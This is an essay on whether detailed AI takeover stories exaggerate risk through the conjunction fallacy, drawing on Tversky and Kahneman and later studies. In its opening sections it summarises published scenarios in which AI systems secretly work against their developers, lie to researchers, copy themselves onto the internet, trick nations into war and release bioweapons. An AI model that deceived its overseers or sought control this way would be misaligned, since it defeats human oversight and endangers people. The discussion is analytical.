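# Detailed AI takeover stories and the conjunction fallacy

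## Takeover stories and the charge that they mislead

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. People may go extinct in the process or survive with no say in what happens next. No takeover has occurred, so writers who consider it a serious danger have often explained it with a takeover story, a step-by-step narrative of how AI systems could end up in control. Some present a scenario forecast, a dated and detailed narrative of what they guess will happen. Others want only to illustrate a possibility.

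One objection to these stories comes from probability theory. Each added detail can only make a story less likely to come true as told, but people often find the detailed version more convincing. If a vivid story leaves readers more worried about AI than the arguments justify, it has misled them, even if its author never claimed it would come true. Defenders answer that people also tend to underrate dangers that nobody has described to them in detail.

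### The stories

Five stories published since 2019 show how much the genre varies. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, has no dates and no named company. In the first half, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever people can measure, such as reported crime or wealth on paper, until human reasoning no longer steers society. In the second half, systems that seek influence for themselves behave well until some shock sets off a chain of failures from which humans cannot recover.

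*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) is openly fictional. A model in training at a company called MoogleBook reads a web page about a villainous paperclip-making AI, begins to imitate that character, copies itself onto the internet and knocks humanity offline in about a week.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the scenario forecast among the five. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research in 2027 and builds an AI that secretly works against it. In one ending, that AI kills everyone. In the other, the United States slows AI development, and a committee of company leaders and officials gains control of an obedient superintelligence. This concentrates power alarmingly but leaves humans in charge.

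*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) follows a model called U3 that tricks the United States and China into a war and then releases engineered pathogens. The few survivors live in confinement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) devotes one of its three parts to the story of Sable, an AI that is trained by a fictional company called Galvanic and destroys humanity.

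### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule is the law that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone or B alone. It follows from the way probabilities combine:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is at most 1, so the product is at most P(A). Adding a detail lowers the story's probability unless the detail is certain to follow from the rest of the story.

A longer story works the same way, with one multiplication for each step. AI 2027's summary of its extinction ending divides naturally into eight steps. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a probability of 0.8 given all the earlier ones.

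| Step | Probability that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| OpenBrain automates coding | 0.80 |
| China steals the AI model | 0.64 |
| OpenBrain's AI develops hostile long-term goals | 0.51 |
| Researchers catch the AI lying, and the news leaks | 0.41 |
| OpenBrain races on regardless | 0.33 |
| The US government deploys the AI widely | 0.26 |
| The AI gets enough robots to do without people | 0.21 |
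| The AI releases a bioweapon that kills everyone | 0.17 |

A reader who finds each of the eight steps quite likely, at a probability of 0.8, should still put the odds at about five to one against the whole story. The result depends heavily on the probability given to each step. At 0.9 a step, the whole story has a probability of 0.43, and at 0.5 a step, it has a probability of 1 in 256. The full scenario also contains far more than eight claims.

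The arithmetic can also mislead in the sceptic's favour if someone overlooks the phrase "given that all the earlier ones have happened". A very fast build-up of robots may look improbable on its own, perhaps 0.1, but much more probable, perhaps 0.8, in a world where a government has already handed its industrial planning to a superhuman AI. Someone who puts 0.1 into the chain where 0.8 belongs will get 0.02 for the whole story instead of 0.17.

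### Three different probabilities

The 0.17 figure, if correct, is the probability that every step of this story happens as told. For most detailed stories that probability is tiny, whether or not they involve disaster. For example, a detailed history of the next ten years in which AI turns out well is also very unlikely to come true as written.

The probability of AI takeover is the probability of the whole outcome class, which includes every way a takeover could happen. One story describes only one of those ways, so the probability of takeover is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate routes. Two of the eight steps above, the Chinese theft and the leak, seem unnecessary, because an AI could take over without either. If the other six steps each keep their 0.8 whether or not those two happen, the chance of all six is 0.26. That figure covers the versions of the story with both the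 theft and the leak, only the theft, only the leak, and neither. The probability rises further if the last step becomes "the AI gains lasting control by any means". The Alignment Forum's *Burdensome details* entry gives the general principle that a person needs evidence for every detail asserted, while the details left open "can be summed over".

Christiano said in his recorded talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that you could cut almost every single point he was about to make and some risk would remain. A new premise can likewise change one story a great deal without much changing the broader class of takeover stories. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind it, whereas *AI 2027* had one dominant company. A reader who finds the newer premise more realistic has good reason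 to doubt the exact events of *AI 2027*, but has learned much less about whether AI systems will take over.

The probability of the exact story is only a lower bound on the probability of takeover. If the story has a probability of 0.17, takeover has a probability of at least 0.17. If the story has a probability of one in a million, takeover could still be anything from one in a million to nearly certain. This is a weaker defense of the writers than it may seem, because being able to imagine many routes to takeover does not make their total probability large. A thousand separate routes at one in a million each add up to only one in a thousand.

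The probability of takeover by a given date also cannot exceed the probability of takeover at any time, because the date is an added condition. Someone could, without contradiction, assign 20% to takeover this century, 2% to takeover by the end of 2030, and one in a million to the extinction ending of *AI 2027* happening exactly as written. If 2030 ended without a takeover and the person had learned nothing else relevant, their estimate for the century should fall only to about 18% (0.18 divided by 0.98). A missed date can therefore count seriously against a forecast and still leave most of the estimated risk in place.

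### The charge

The charge that takeover stories mislead rests on three claims about how readers think: added detail makes a story feel more probable, picturing an event makes it easier to call to mind and therefore easier to expect, and people mistake a story's coherence for evidence that it is true. Any one of these claims could be true without the others.

Yudkowsky made the complaint about detail nearly two decades before he co-wrote a takeover story. In May 2006 someone on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology, asked him about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions. He replied that Kurzweil deserved a detailed critique, and pasted in a draft book section on the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging "A and B" more probable than one of its parts. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) extended the point to futurists generally, reasoning that if people make this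 error as readily as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments indicate, one might expect futurists to produce "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories".

His explanation was representativeness, the tendency to judge how probable something is by how well it fits one's picture of the situation. A detail that fits well can then make up for one that fits badly, as if the two averaged out. Yudkowsky proposed that people should instead add improbabilities, measured in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim worth one bit and a further claim worth four make five bits together, or a probability of 1 in 32. Averaging them gives two and a half bits, which makes the pair look more likely than the four-bit claim alone. On this scale a step with a probability of 0.8 adds only about a third of a bit, which may be why a reader can accept eight of them in a row without noticing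 how improbable the whole sequence has become.

*Burdensome Details* also describes how people treat support for one part of a story as support for the rest. A speaker presents several strange ideas together and defends one of them well, and the listener accepts them all. Yudkowsky's remedy was to ask of each detail, "How do we know this detail?" His example was a story of nanotechnological war in which China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement. He asked how the storyteller knew it would be China.

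When Yudkowsky repeated the point at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) called it ridiculous, because "plausible does not mean probable". The objection has some merit. A reader may call the longer story more plausible because it is easier to follow, without assigning it a higher probability. The charge that such stories mislead holds only if they raise the probabilities readers would state.

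The worry about imagining rests on availability, the habit of judging how probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. No AI takeover has happened, so a story supplies an imagined example. Partway through his story, Clymer says that a 22-year-old programmer is poorly placed to invent a superintelligence's weapons programme, and that his guesses are probably wildly off. He finishes anyway, to satisfy the part of him that will not believe "until I see with my mind's eye", which is the tendency that worries critics.

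But the same habit can make people complacent. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research on people living on flood plains, who seemed not to worry about floods larger than those they remembered. He suggests that people may similarly underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. If readers underestimate the risk of an AI takeover, a story that helps them picture one could make their estimate more accurate or push it too high, so a rise in worry after reading is not enough to show an error.

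A competent novelist can produce narrative coherence at will, making the parts of a story fit together well as causes and effects. This point is closest to the complaint that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, make in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They object that nearly every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book opens with an allegory or is itself fiction. In the chapter that makes the main case for expecting hostile AI, they count a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words of vignettes about a hypothetical company, and "effectively zero empirical research".

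Barnett and colleagues never mention the conjunction fallacy, and most of their essay would still apply if Yudkowsky and Soares had left Sable out of the book. They dispute the book's analogy between evolution and AI training, and they argue that the examples of AI misbehaviour in its online appendix show human vices rather than alien motives. The Lawfare review credits the book with persuasive prose but lists three questions it leaves open: how hard it is to align AI with human wishes, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. These points all concern AI takeover in general, so a reader who granted that Sable's story is wildly improbable would still have to answer them.

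In 2008 Yudkowsky had already applied the conjunction rule to reassurances about technology. Someone who says that a technology is safe because of A, B, C, D and E is also telling a detailed story. If the failure of any one of the five would be fatal, the technology is safe only if all five hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is 59%. He called extinction, by contrast, a disjunctive event, meaning that it could happen in any of several ways, and people tend to underestimate the probability of such events. Seven independent dangers of 10% each give a 52% chance that at least one will strike. Yudkowsky remarked that such lists make for an "awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy". He also pointed out that vivid scenarios draw money towards narrow defences, a problem that has little to do with how worried people are overall. He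 cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had complained that the US government was guarding specific targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

Seventeen years later, Yudkowsky and Soares chose to tell a single vivid story. In *Resources for Part II*, the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it one possibility among many and argue that many paths lead to the same destination. They explain on the book's website that they picked their particular setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", and that they made Sable's expansion especially slow and comprehensible. These are storytelling reasons that do little to answer the question "How do we know this detail?", and the story would fail Yudkowsky's own test if it were meant as a forecast. It needs less support as an illustration, because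 the book's argument doesn't depend on every detail. AI in Context's video retelling simplified or cut several plot points to fit into 40 minutes without losing anything the argument needs.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, a reader called Richard defended detailed stories about the future as illustrations. He wrote that most people who tell them mean that something like this will happen, and that many listeners cannot grasp a general warning without an example. *Frankenstein*, he argued, has almost no chance of coming true as written, but it conveys the danger of reckless experiments better than an abstract statement would. He added that some people will mistake the fictional details for the claim.

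## How an added cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Yudkowsky's complaint about detailed futures drew on experiments by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), they gave dozens of problems to more than 3,000 people and found that they broke the conjunction rule in most of the settings tried. The best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option was chosen by 85% of them, though it cannot be more probable than the first because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

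They then tried several ways to eliminate the error. When they changed "bank teller" to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. When they asked people which statement they would rather bet on for $10, 56% picked the narrower one. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, with 36% making the error. But statistical training helped only when the overlap between the two statements was easy to see. When the statements were in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller.

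When Tversky and Kahneman described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, without the personality sketch, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. They attributed the error the sketch produces to representativeness, meaning that people judge probability by resemblance. The sketch makes Linda sound like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism to "bank teller" improves the match even though fewer women fit both descriptions. Rankings by probability and by resemblance were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

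### Floods, Poland and oil

The events in a takeover story lead to one another, whereas in the Linda problem, being a feminist doesn't lead Linda to become a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that adding a cause would make an outcome seem likelier, much as adding a detail that resembles Linda does. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in the following year. In one problem, half the students judged the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people.

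That July they put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group judged the chance that Washington and Moscow would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and another judged the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland.

| Outcome in 1983 | Judged by | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with the cause |
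|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood drowning over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | California earthquake | 3.1% |
| Break in US–Soviet relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that reduces the effect of a few very high answers. In every row, the narrower event got the higher estimate. The forecasters rated the break together with an invasion as more than three times as likely as the break from any cause.

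The oil example produced a smaller gap than Poland. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that this was because a huge fall in oil consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning the prices adds little. A study of motives gave a result consistent with this guess. They described John P., a meek importer with a conviction for smuggling, and asked students to rank what a police investigation might conclude about him. One version of the list included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", and the other added that he did it to prevent the employee from talking to the police. When the list gave the motive, 50% of students ranked the killing as likelier than Mr. P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% when it didn't.

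Tversky and Kahneman reported the same pattern in other problems of this type. Adding a motive or cause tended to raise the judged probability of an act when it explained the act reasonably well, seemed fairly likely in itself, and was not something people would have thought of unprompted. *AI 2027* contains a detail that closely fits this description. China steals OpenBrain's AI model, which gives OpenBrain a reason to keep racing after its researchers have caught the AI lying. The theft helps explain to readers why a company would behave so recklessly. If each step has a probability of 0.8, as in the earlier illustration, including the theft cuts the probability of the exact story by a fifth, but it may well be one of the details that make the story convincing.

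That reaction is partly right. If a company is more likely to race after a theft, someone who learns that a theft has happened should raise their estimate of a race. But it would be a mistake to treat "a theft and then a race" as more likely than "a race", since the race could also happen for commercial reasons or out of overconfidence.

### One person's answers and two groups' averages

Each person in the flood and Poland studies saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Tversky and Kahneman reserved the word "fallacy" for cases like the Linda choice, where one person compares both statements and judges the more detailed one likelier. When the violation appeared only in a comparison of two groups' averages, they called it a "conjunction error".

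A comparison between groups shows that the description changed the estimates, but not which estimate was wrong. The students who gave floods 2.2% may have forgotten about earthquakes, the students who gave the earthquake flood 3.1% may have been swayed by a good story, or both. If the true chance of a deadly earthquake flood had been 3%, the longer description would have made the estimates more accurate. Tversky and Kahneman called the earthquake "a reminder" and described the underlying tendency as overestimating events that fit, underestimating events that don't, or some of each. Some later writers go further and treat an added detail as new information for the reader.

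At least one of the two averages has to be wrong, and the participants had no way to notice. Tversky and Kahneman thought this was closer to ordinary life than the Linda choice, because a doctor or political analyst usually considers one event at a time and rarely has the broader version to compare it with.

### How the cause does its work

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether an added detail misleads people because it seems causally linked to the outcome or just because it sounds likely. They told 115 students that a Mr. F. had been picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second answer, which is wrong, was chosen by 58%. For other students, the second option was that Mr. F. had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr. G. was over 55. A randomly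 chosen man is equally likely to be over 55 in both versions, but Mr. G.'s age has nothing to do with Mr. F.'s heart, and the error rate fell to 29%.

Their explanation relies on conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. People find it natural to ask how likely a heart attack is in a man over 55, but much less natural to ask how many men in the whole population are over 55 and have had a heart attack. The answer to the easier question then serves as an anchor, a starting value that pulls the final estimate towards it.

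Suppose a forecaster in 1982 thought an invasion of Poland had a 1% chance, and that a diplomatic break would follow an invasion 20% of the time. The chance of both is 0.2%. But reading the scenario brings the 20% to mind, and giving it even a little weight can raise the forecaster's answer well above 0.2%.

Misreading the question does not fully explain the fallacy. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, the average answer was 59%. Students who had committed the fallacy when asked what percentage of all the men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack gave an average of 45%. That is significantly lower, so most of them cannot just have answered the easier question about men over 55 by mistake, although 45% is still very high for a sample of men of all ages.

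### Averages and products

Psychologists have proposed several models in which people roughly average the probabilities of a conjunction's parts, as Yudkowsky described. Suppose we add a ninth step, with a probability of 0.95, to the eight-step story from the previous section. The new step might be that the AI conceals its plans until it is ready to act.

| | Average of the steps | Probability of the whole story |
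|---|---|---|
| Eight steps at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.168 |
| The same eight, plus one at 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.159 |

Someone who averages the likelihoods of the steps will find the longer story slightly more believable, though it is slightly less probable. Any added step likelier than the current average has this effect, so an author could keep raising the average by adding such steps.

Tversky and Kahneman didn't think averaging could be the whole explanation, because an average always lies between the numbers that go into it. They described Peter, a student runner whose best mile that season was 4 minutes 6 seconds. They asked students to rank several outcomes, among them that he would run the second half-mile in under 1:55, that he would run the mile in under 4 minutes, and that he would do both. Nearly half the students, 48%, ranked "both" above each of the two parts, which averaging the parts can't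 produce. The heart-attack problem is also evidence against simple averaging, since moving the age from Mr. F. to Mr. G. didn't change the separate probabilities but still halved the errors. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that averaging might cause some errors, particularly when people work with numerical probabilities.

### Support for the added detail

A more recent account distinguishes a detail that is probable from a detail that the rest of the story supports. Philosophers call this support inductive confirmation. Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was before, and one simple measure of confirmation is the size of the increase:

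support = P(hypothesis given the evidence) − P(hypothesis)

Almost everybody owns an umbrella, so a woman with a violin degree very probably owns one, but learning about her degree hardly changes that probability. If 1% of people give music lessons, and 40% of people with a violin degree do, then learning about her degree gives the hypothesis that she gives lessons a support of 0.39 (0.40 − 0.01). She is still much less likely to give lessons than to own an umbrella.

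*On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) reports four experiments testing whether the fallacy depends on how probable an added detail is or on how strongly the evidence supports it. In one, participants read that O. has a degree in violin performance and chose the most probable of three statements: that O. is an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Only the first is correct. Among participants who answered wrongly, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. In another problem, about a Swiss person, 79% of the wrong answers included "can ski" and 21% "has a driving license", although participants thought the license was more likely. If people judged a conjunction by averaging the probabilities of its parts, they would have favored the umbrella and the license, because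 those details would raise the average more.

On this view, the effect of the ninth step in the table could depend on its content. "The AI conceals its plans" could make the story more believable because it follows from what the reader already knows about the deceptive AI. "The company's cafeteria stays open" is at least as likely, but adding it probably wouldn't make the story more believable.

Tentori's review chapter, *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, describes the confirmation account as a more exact version of representativeness. It also reports a 2018 study in which Tentori and her colleagues gave 82 experienced internists the blood results of a man with chronic anaemia and red blood cells of normal size. Thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, usually makes the cells small, and alcoholism usually makes them large. Either condition alone fits the results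 badly, but together their effects can cancel out and leave the cells a normal size. Of the internists, 68% judged the combination likelier than thalassemia, 60% judged it likelier than alcoholism, and 49% ranked it above both.

The internists were right that the second illness filled a gap in the explanation, and wrong only in thinking that this made two illnesses more probable than one. Writers of takeover stories fill gaps in the same way all the time. Readers of an early draft ask why nobody unplugged the machine, so the author adds a scene that explains it. The scene may deal with a real objection, and the story needs some answer to it, but naming one answer can't make the story more probable than leaving the answer open.

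Later tests have given the confirmation account less support. In *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge five problems, including Linda, the violinist and the heart attack, and to rate how strongly the evidence supported the added detail. Between 33% and 44% committed the fallacy on each problem. In the problems with a character sketch, people who saw stronger support for the added detail were not significantly more likely to make the error. Results were mixed for the two problems without a sketch, where one event directly supports the other. The link was significant in a statistical model that let its strength vary from person to person, but fell just short of significance in a simpler model. The sample was small for a question like this, so the results weaken the theory but don't refute it.

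Another possible explanation for the umbrella result is that music lessons are more relevant than umbrellas to a conversation about a violinist. In *The conjunction fallacy*, Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023) made the added detail more relevant without changing its probability or support, and the fallacy became more common. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of how number skills relate to probability judgments, attributes the error partly to a weighted form of averaging and partly to confirmation, which seems reasonable. None of these accounts explains all the results, and a writer's best details are usually supported, relevant and likely at the same time.

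For long stories, the most interesting disagreement is about chains, in which one event leads to a second and the second to a third. Trpin and Hartmann (2024), in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, argue that the confirmation account makes the wrong prediction about them. In their example, an egg has hatched, and people must say whether it is more probable that a hen brooded on it or that it was fertilized and a hen brooded on it. In a strict chain, fertilization affects hatching only by making a hen more likely to brood on the egg. Once we know that a hen brooded on it, the hatching gives no further support to fertilization, so the confirmation account predicts no fallacy. Trpin and Hartmann expect people to choose the longer statement anyway, because it explains the hatching better.

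They measure explanatory power by comparing how well a set of hypotheses hangs together with what happened, C₁, and how well it hangs together with the opposite, C₂:

explanatory power = (C₁ − C₂) / (C₁ + C₂)

They expect people to commit the fallacy when adding an event to the account raises this figure, and to commit it more often when the rise is bigger.

The egg is an awkward example because an unfertilized egg won't hatch. Anyone who knows that the egg hatched can take fertilization for granted, which makes the two statements equally probable. Trpin and Hartmann say that a real experiment might need a different example, and they suggest a composer who writes a film score, an orchestra that records it, and a film that moves its audience more as a result. They proposed the theory without testing it. If they are right, people are prone to the error when they judge a chain of causes, and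 most takeover stories are chains of causes.

### What people mean by "probable"

In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer doubted that the Linda problem showed an error. In ordinary speech "probable" can mean plausible or believable, and they argue that the sketch of Linda pushes people towards these meanings. Listeners generally assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. Linda's philosophy degree would be irrelevant if the question were only about the logic of "and", so people reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants to hear which description suits her.

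To find out what people took "probability" to mean, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain the word to an imaginary participant who didn't know it. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. The students gave 39 paraphrases in total, only seven of them mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. These answers give some support to the New Atlantis reporter's distinction between plausible and probable.

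This is a serious objection to the 85% figure, but it applies less well to experiments that never use the word. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times, and offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with a green added at the front. The longer sequence looks more typical of a mostly green die, but it can't appear without the shorter one appearing inside it. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence. The flood and Poland results are also hard to explain by vocabulary, because participants answered on a scale of percentages.

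People might instead misread the shorter statement. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" could take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Or they might read "and" more loosely than "both are true". Tentori reviews attempts to rule out these readings. Some experimenters added "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option. Others had people bet on future events and reminded them that both events had to happen for the bet to pay. Errors became less common in these studies but remained prevalent. Tentori concludes that the original error rates were somewhat inflated, but that more than half of people's judgments are still wrong on a suitable, carefully worded problem. She is a party to this dispute, and the lower rates that Fisk and colleagues found suggest that "more than half" depends a good deal on the problem.

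Gigerenzer also held that probability theory is about repeated events and doesn't apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the two sides' 1996 exchange and largely agrees with Kahneman and Tversky that this point doesn't invalidate their findings. It would also be an odd defense of takeover stories, because humanity can permanently lose control of its future only once. If single events have no probabilities, the figures that worried writers give for AI takeover are meaningless too.

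### Counting cases

The other half of the dispute was about frequencies. Gigerenzer proposed asking people to imagine 100 women who fit Linda's description and to say how many are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. He argued that the fallacy largely disappears when the question is put this way. Tversky and Kahneman had already found something similar with the heart-attack survey. When they asked students for percentages of the men surveyed, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, 25% made this error. When they also asked first for the number of men over 55, 11% made it.

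Both sides accepted that asking "how many" reduces the error, but they disagreed about why. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that "how many" removes the ambiguity in "probable". Tversky and Kahneman thought that picturing 100 individual men makes it easy to see that one group is part of the other.

The second explanation implies that counting should help much less when people can't see both groups. Collins recounts that Kahneman and Tversky tested this by asking Stanford students how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers or feminist bank tellers. Of the 36 students who estimated both numbers, 64% obeyed the rule. But when separate groups of students each estimated only one, the estimates were significantly higher for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers. Gigerenzer replied that this wasn't inconsistent, because no individual had given both answers. Kahneman and Tversky compared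 this argument to saying a trial can't show that one drug is better than another because no patient took both.

For takeover stories, Kahneman and Tversky have the stronger argument in this exchange. The worry is that readers give higher estimates after a detailed description than they would after a plain one, and this can happen even if no reader contradicts themselves.

Hertwig and Kahneman later tried to settle the matter, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments with questions framed as frequencies. The questions were about Linda and about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, who might be a Republican or both a Republican and an artist. Hertwig expected the effect to vanish if the question said "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules out reading "and"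 as "or". Kahneman expected it to remain. His prediction held in two experiments for Linda and in one for James.

Twenty years later, in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in a preregistered study of 1,032 people recruited online. Each person answered only one version of the question about each character. One group estimated that, on average, 9.9 out of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and another estimated that 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists. The stricter "and are" wording gave an average of 19.6, so a loose reading of "and" doesn't seem to explain the effect. The effect did not appear for James, where the average estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists, which is the order the conjunction rule requires.

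The difference may lie in how well the added detail suits the person. Participants thought that 58 in 100 people like Linda were feminists, but only 36 in 100 people like James were artists. The experimenters had chosen the artist detail to fit James, yet it did not make the description more convincing, so extra detail does not always have that effect. Tversky and Kahneman said that they had built their problems to produce errors and that their rates were no guide to how common such errors are in general.

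### From one sentence to a whole story

Someone who reads about Sable in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is in a similar position to the forecasters who judged the invasion of Poland. Both see only the detailed version, with no plain version to compare it with. The events in a story are causally linked, as in the Poland and heart-attack problems, and the author has usually chosen causes that the reader hadn't thought of. The forecasters in Istanbul made the error even though they worked with scenarios professionally, so experience with scenarios probably doesn't protect readers much.

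But the forecasters were judging the invasion and the break in diplomatic relations together. A reader of a takeover story is more likely to form an opinion about AI takeover in general. Overestimating the probability of Sable's story does harm only if it also raises the reader's estimate for takeover in general. The conjunction rule could encourage this. Someone who has put the story at 5% and remembers the rule must put takeover at 5% or more, and they may well raise their estimate for takeover when they should have lowered their estimate for the story. The Linda and Poland experiments did not measure whether people do this.

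These results also don't show how the effect grows with length. In the Poland scenario, adding one cause multiplied the estimate by about 3.4. If eight causes each did the same, an estimate of 0.14% would rise to more than 2,000%, which is impossible, so the effect must fade or stop at some point. It could even reverse. Tversky and Kahneman found far fewer errors when the parts of a conjunction clashed, as with "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby". Readers of a long story have many chances to find a clash, especially if they know something about computer security or biology, and one absurd step may make the rest seem less likely to them.

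The methods that reduced errors in the laboratory only partly apply to AI takeover stories. Asking for the share of men over 55 before asking about heart attacks cut the error rate from 65% to 31%, and a reader can do something similar by giving each step of a story its own probability before judging the whole. Counting cases is harder, because a health survey has 100 actual men in it, whereas a reader thinking about AI would have to imagine 100 ways the coming decades could go, then count those in which AI systems take over and, among those, the ones in which China steals the model first. The Stanford result suggests that the reader needs to make both counts, because people who estimated only the detailed case made errors even when they were counting.

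## How imagining an event and following a story change belief

A reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* spends much longer reading about Sable than the forecasters in Istanbul spent reading a sentence about Poland, and pictures one scene after another. Picturing an event or following a story about it can change how likely it seems, even when nobody compares a longer description with a shorter one.

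### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman argued in *Availability* (1973) that judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall or imagine than rare ones. The method fails when examples are easy to produce for some other reason. They asked 152 people about five letters, including K and R, that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Words are much easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 people judged the first position more common for most of the five letters.

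In another of their puzzles, they showed people two patterns of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two, and asked how many paths ran from top to bottom if a path used one cross from each row. The median guesses were 40 for the first pattern and 18 for the second, but the correct answer for both is 512 (8³ and 2⁹). People seem to notice a few paths and extrapolate far too little from them. Someone who tries to list the ways AI could take over may also undercount them, especially if each way has many steps, although the combined probability of many unlikely routes can still be very small.

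A particular war or an AI takeover has no past instances to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge such events by trying to construct a scenario that leads from the present to the event. If they can't think of a reasonable scenario, they treat the event as impossible or very unlikely. If they think of many, or of one that is especially compelling, the event seems probable. This fits both the critics' worry that a compelling story makes a takeover seem too likely and the defenders' worry that people who can't imagine a takeover will dismiss it.

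Tversky and Kahneman's example was a film in which an accident or malfunction starts a nuclear war. They wrote that many viewers must have noticed that such a war seemed more likely for a while afterwards, but they appealed to readers' own experience and did not measure the effect. The film shows a single accident, but the viewer's worry is about accidental nuclear war in general. A takeover story could similarly make readers worry about AI takeover in general, not just the scenario it describes.

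They also expected a compelling scenario to make it harder to think of others, particularly ones that end differently. They described a "fallacy of initiative", in which a chess player explores his own options in detail but treats his opponent's plan as more or less fixed. Clymer's story follows U3's plan closely, so a reader may forget how many things the human side could try. Someone who pictures the same conflict from the human side may make the opposite mistake and imagine an AI that does nothing to avoid being switched off.

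Causes of death are a useful test of these ideas because their true frequencies are on record. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that people overestimated how often some causes kill and underestimated others that kill equally often. People also tended in general to overestimate small frequencies and underestimate large ones. If that tendency extends to events that have never happened, a person could overestimate the chance of an AI takeover without having read any story about it.

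### Running the event in the mind

Eight years later, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) returned to imagined scenarios, which they thought researchers had neglected. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, they suggested that people judge some events by running a rough model of the situation in their heads. For example, someone who wonders whether the United States will send troops to secure Saudi oil fields in the next decade imagines the current international situation and looks for a path from there to the invasion. The easier it is to imagine such a path, the more probable the invasion seems.

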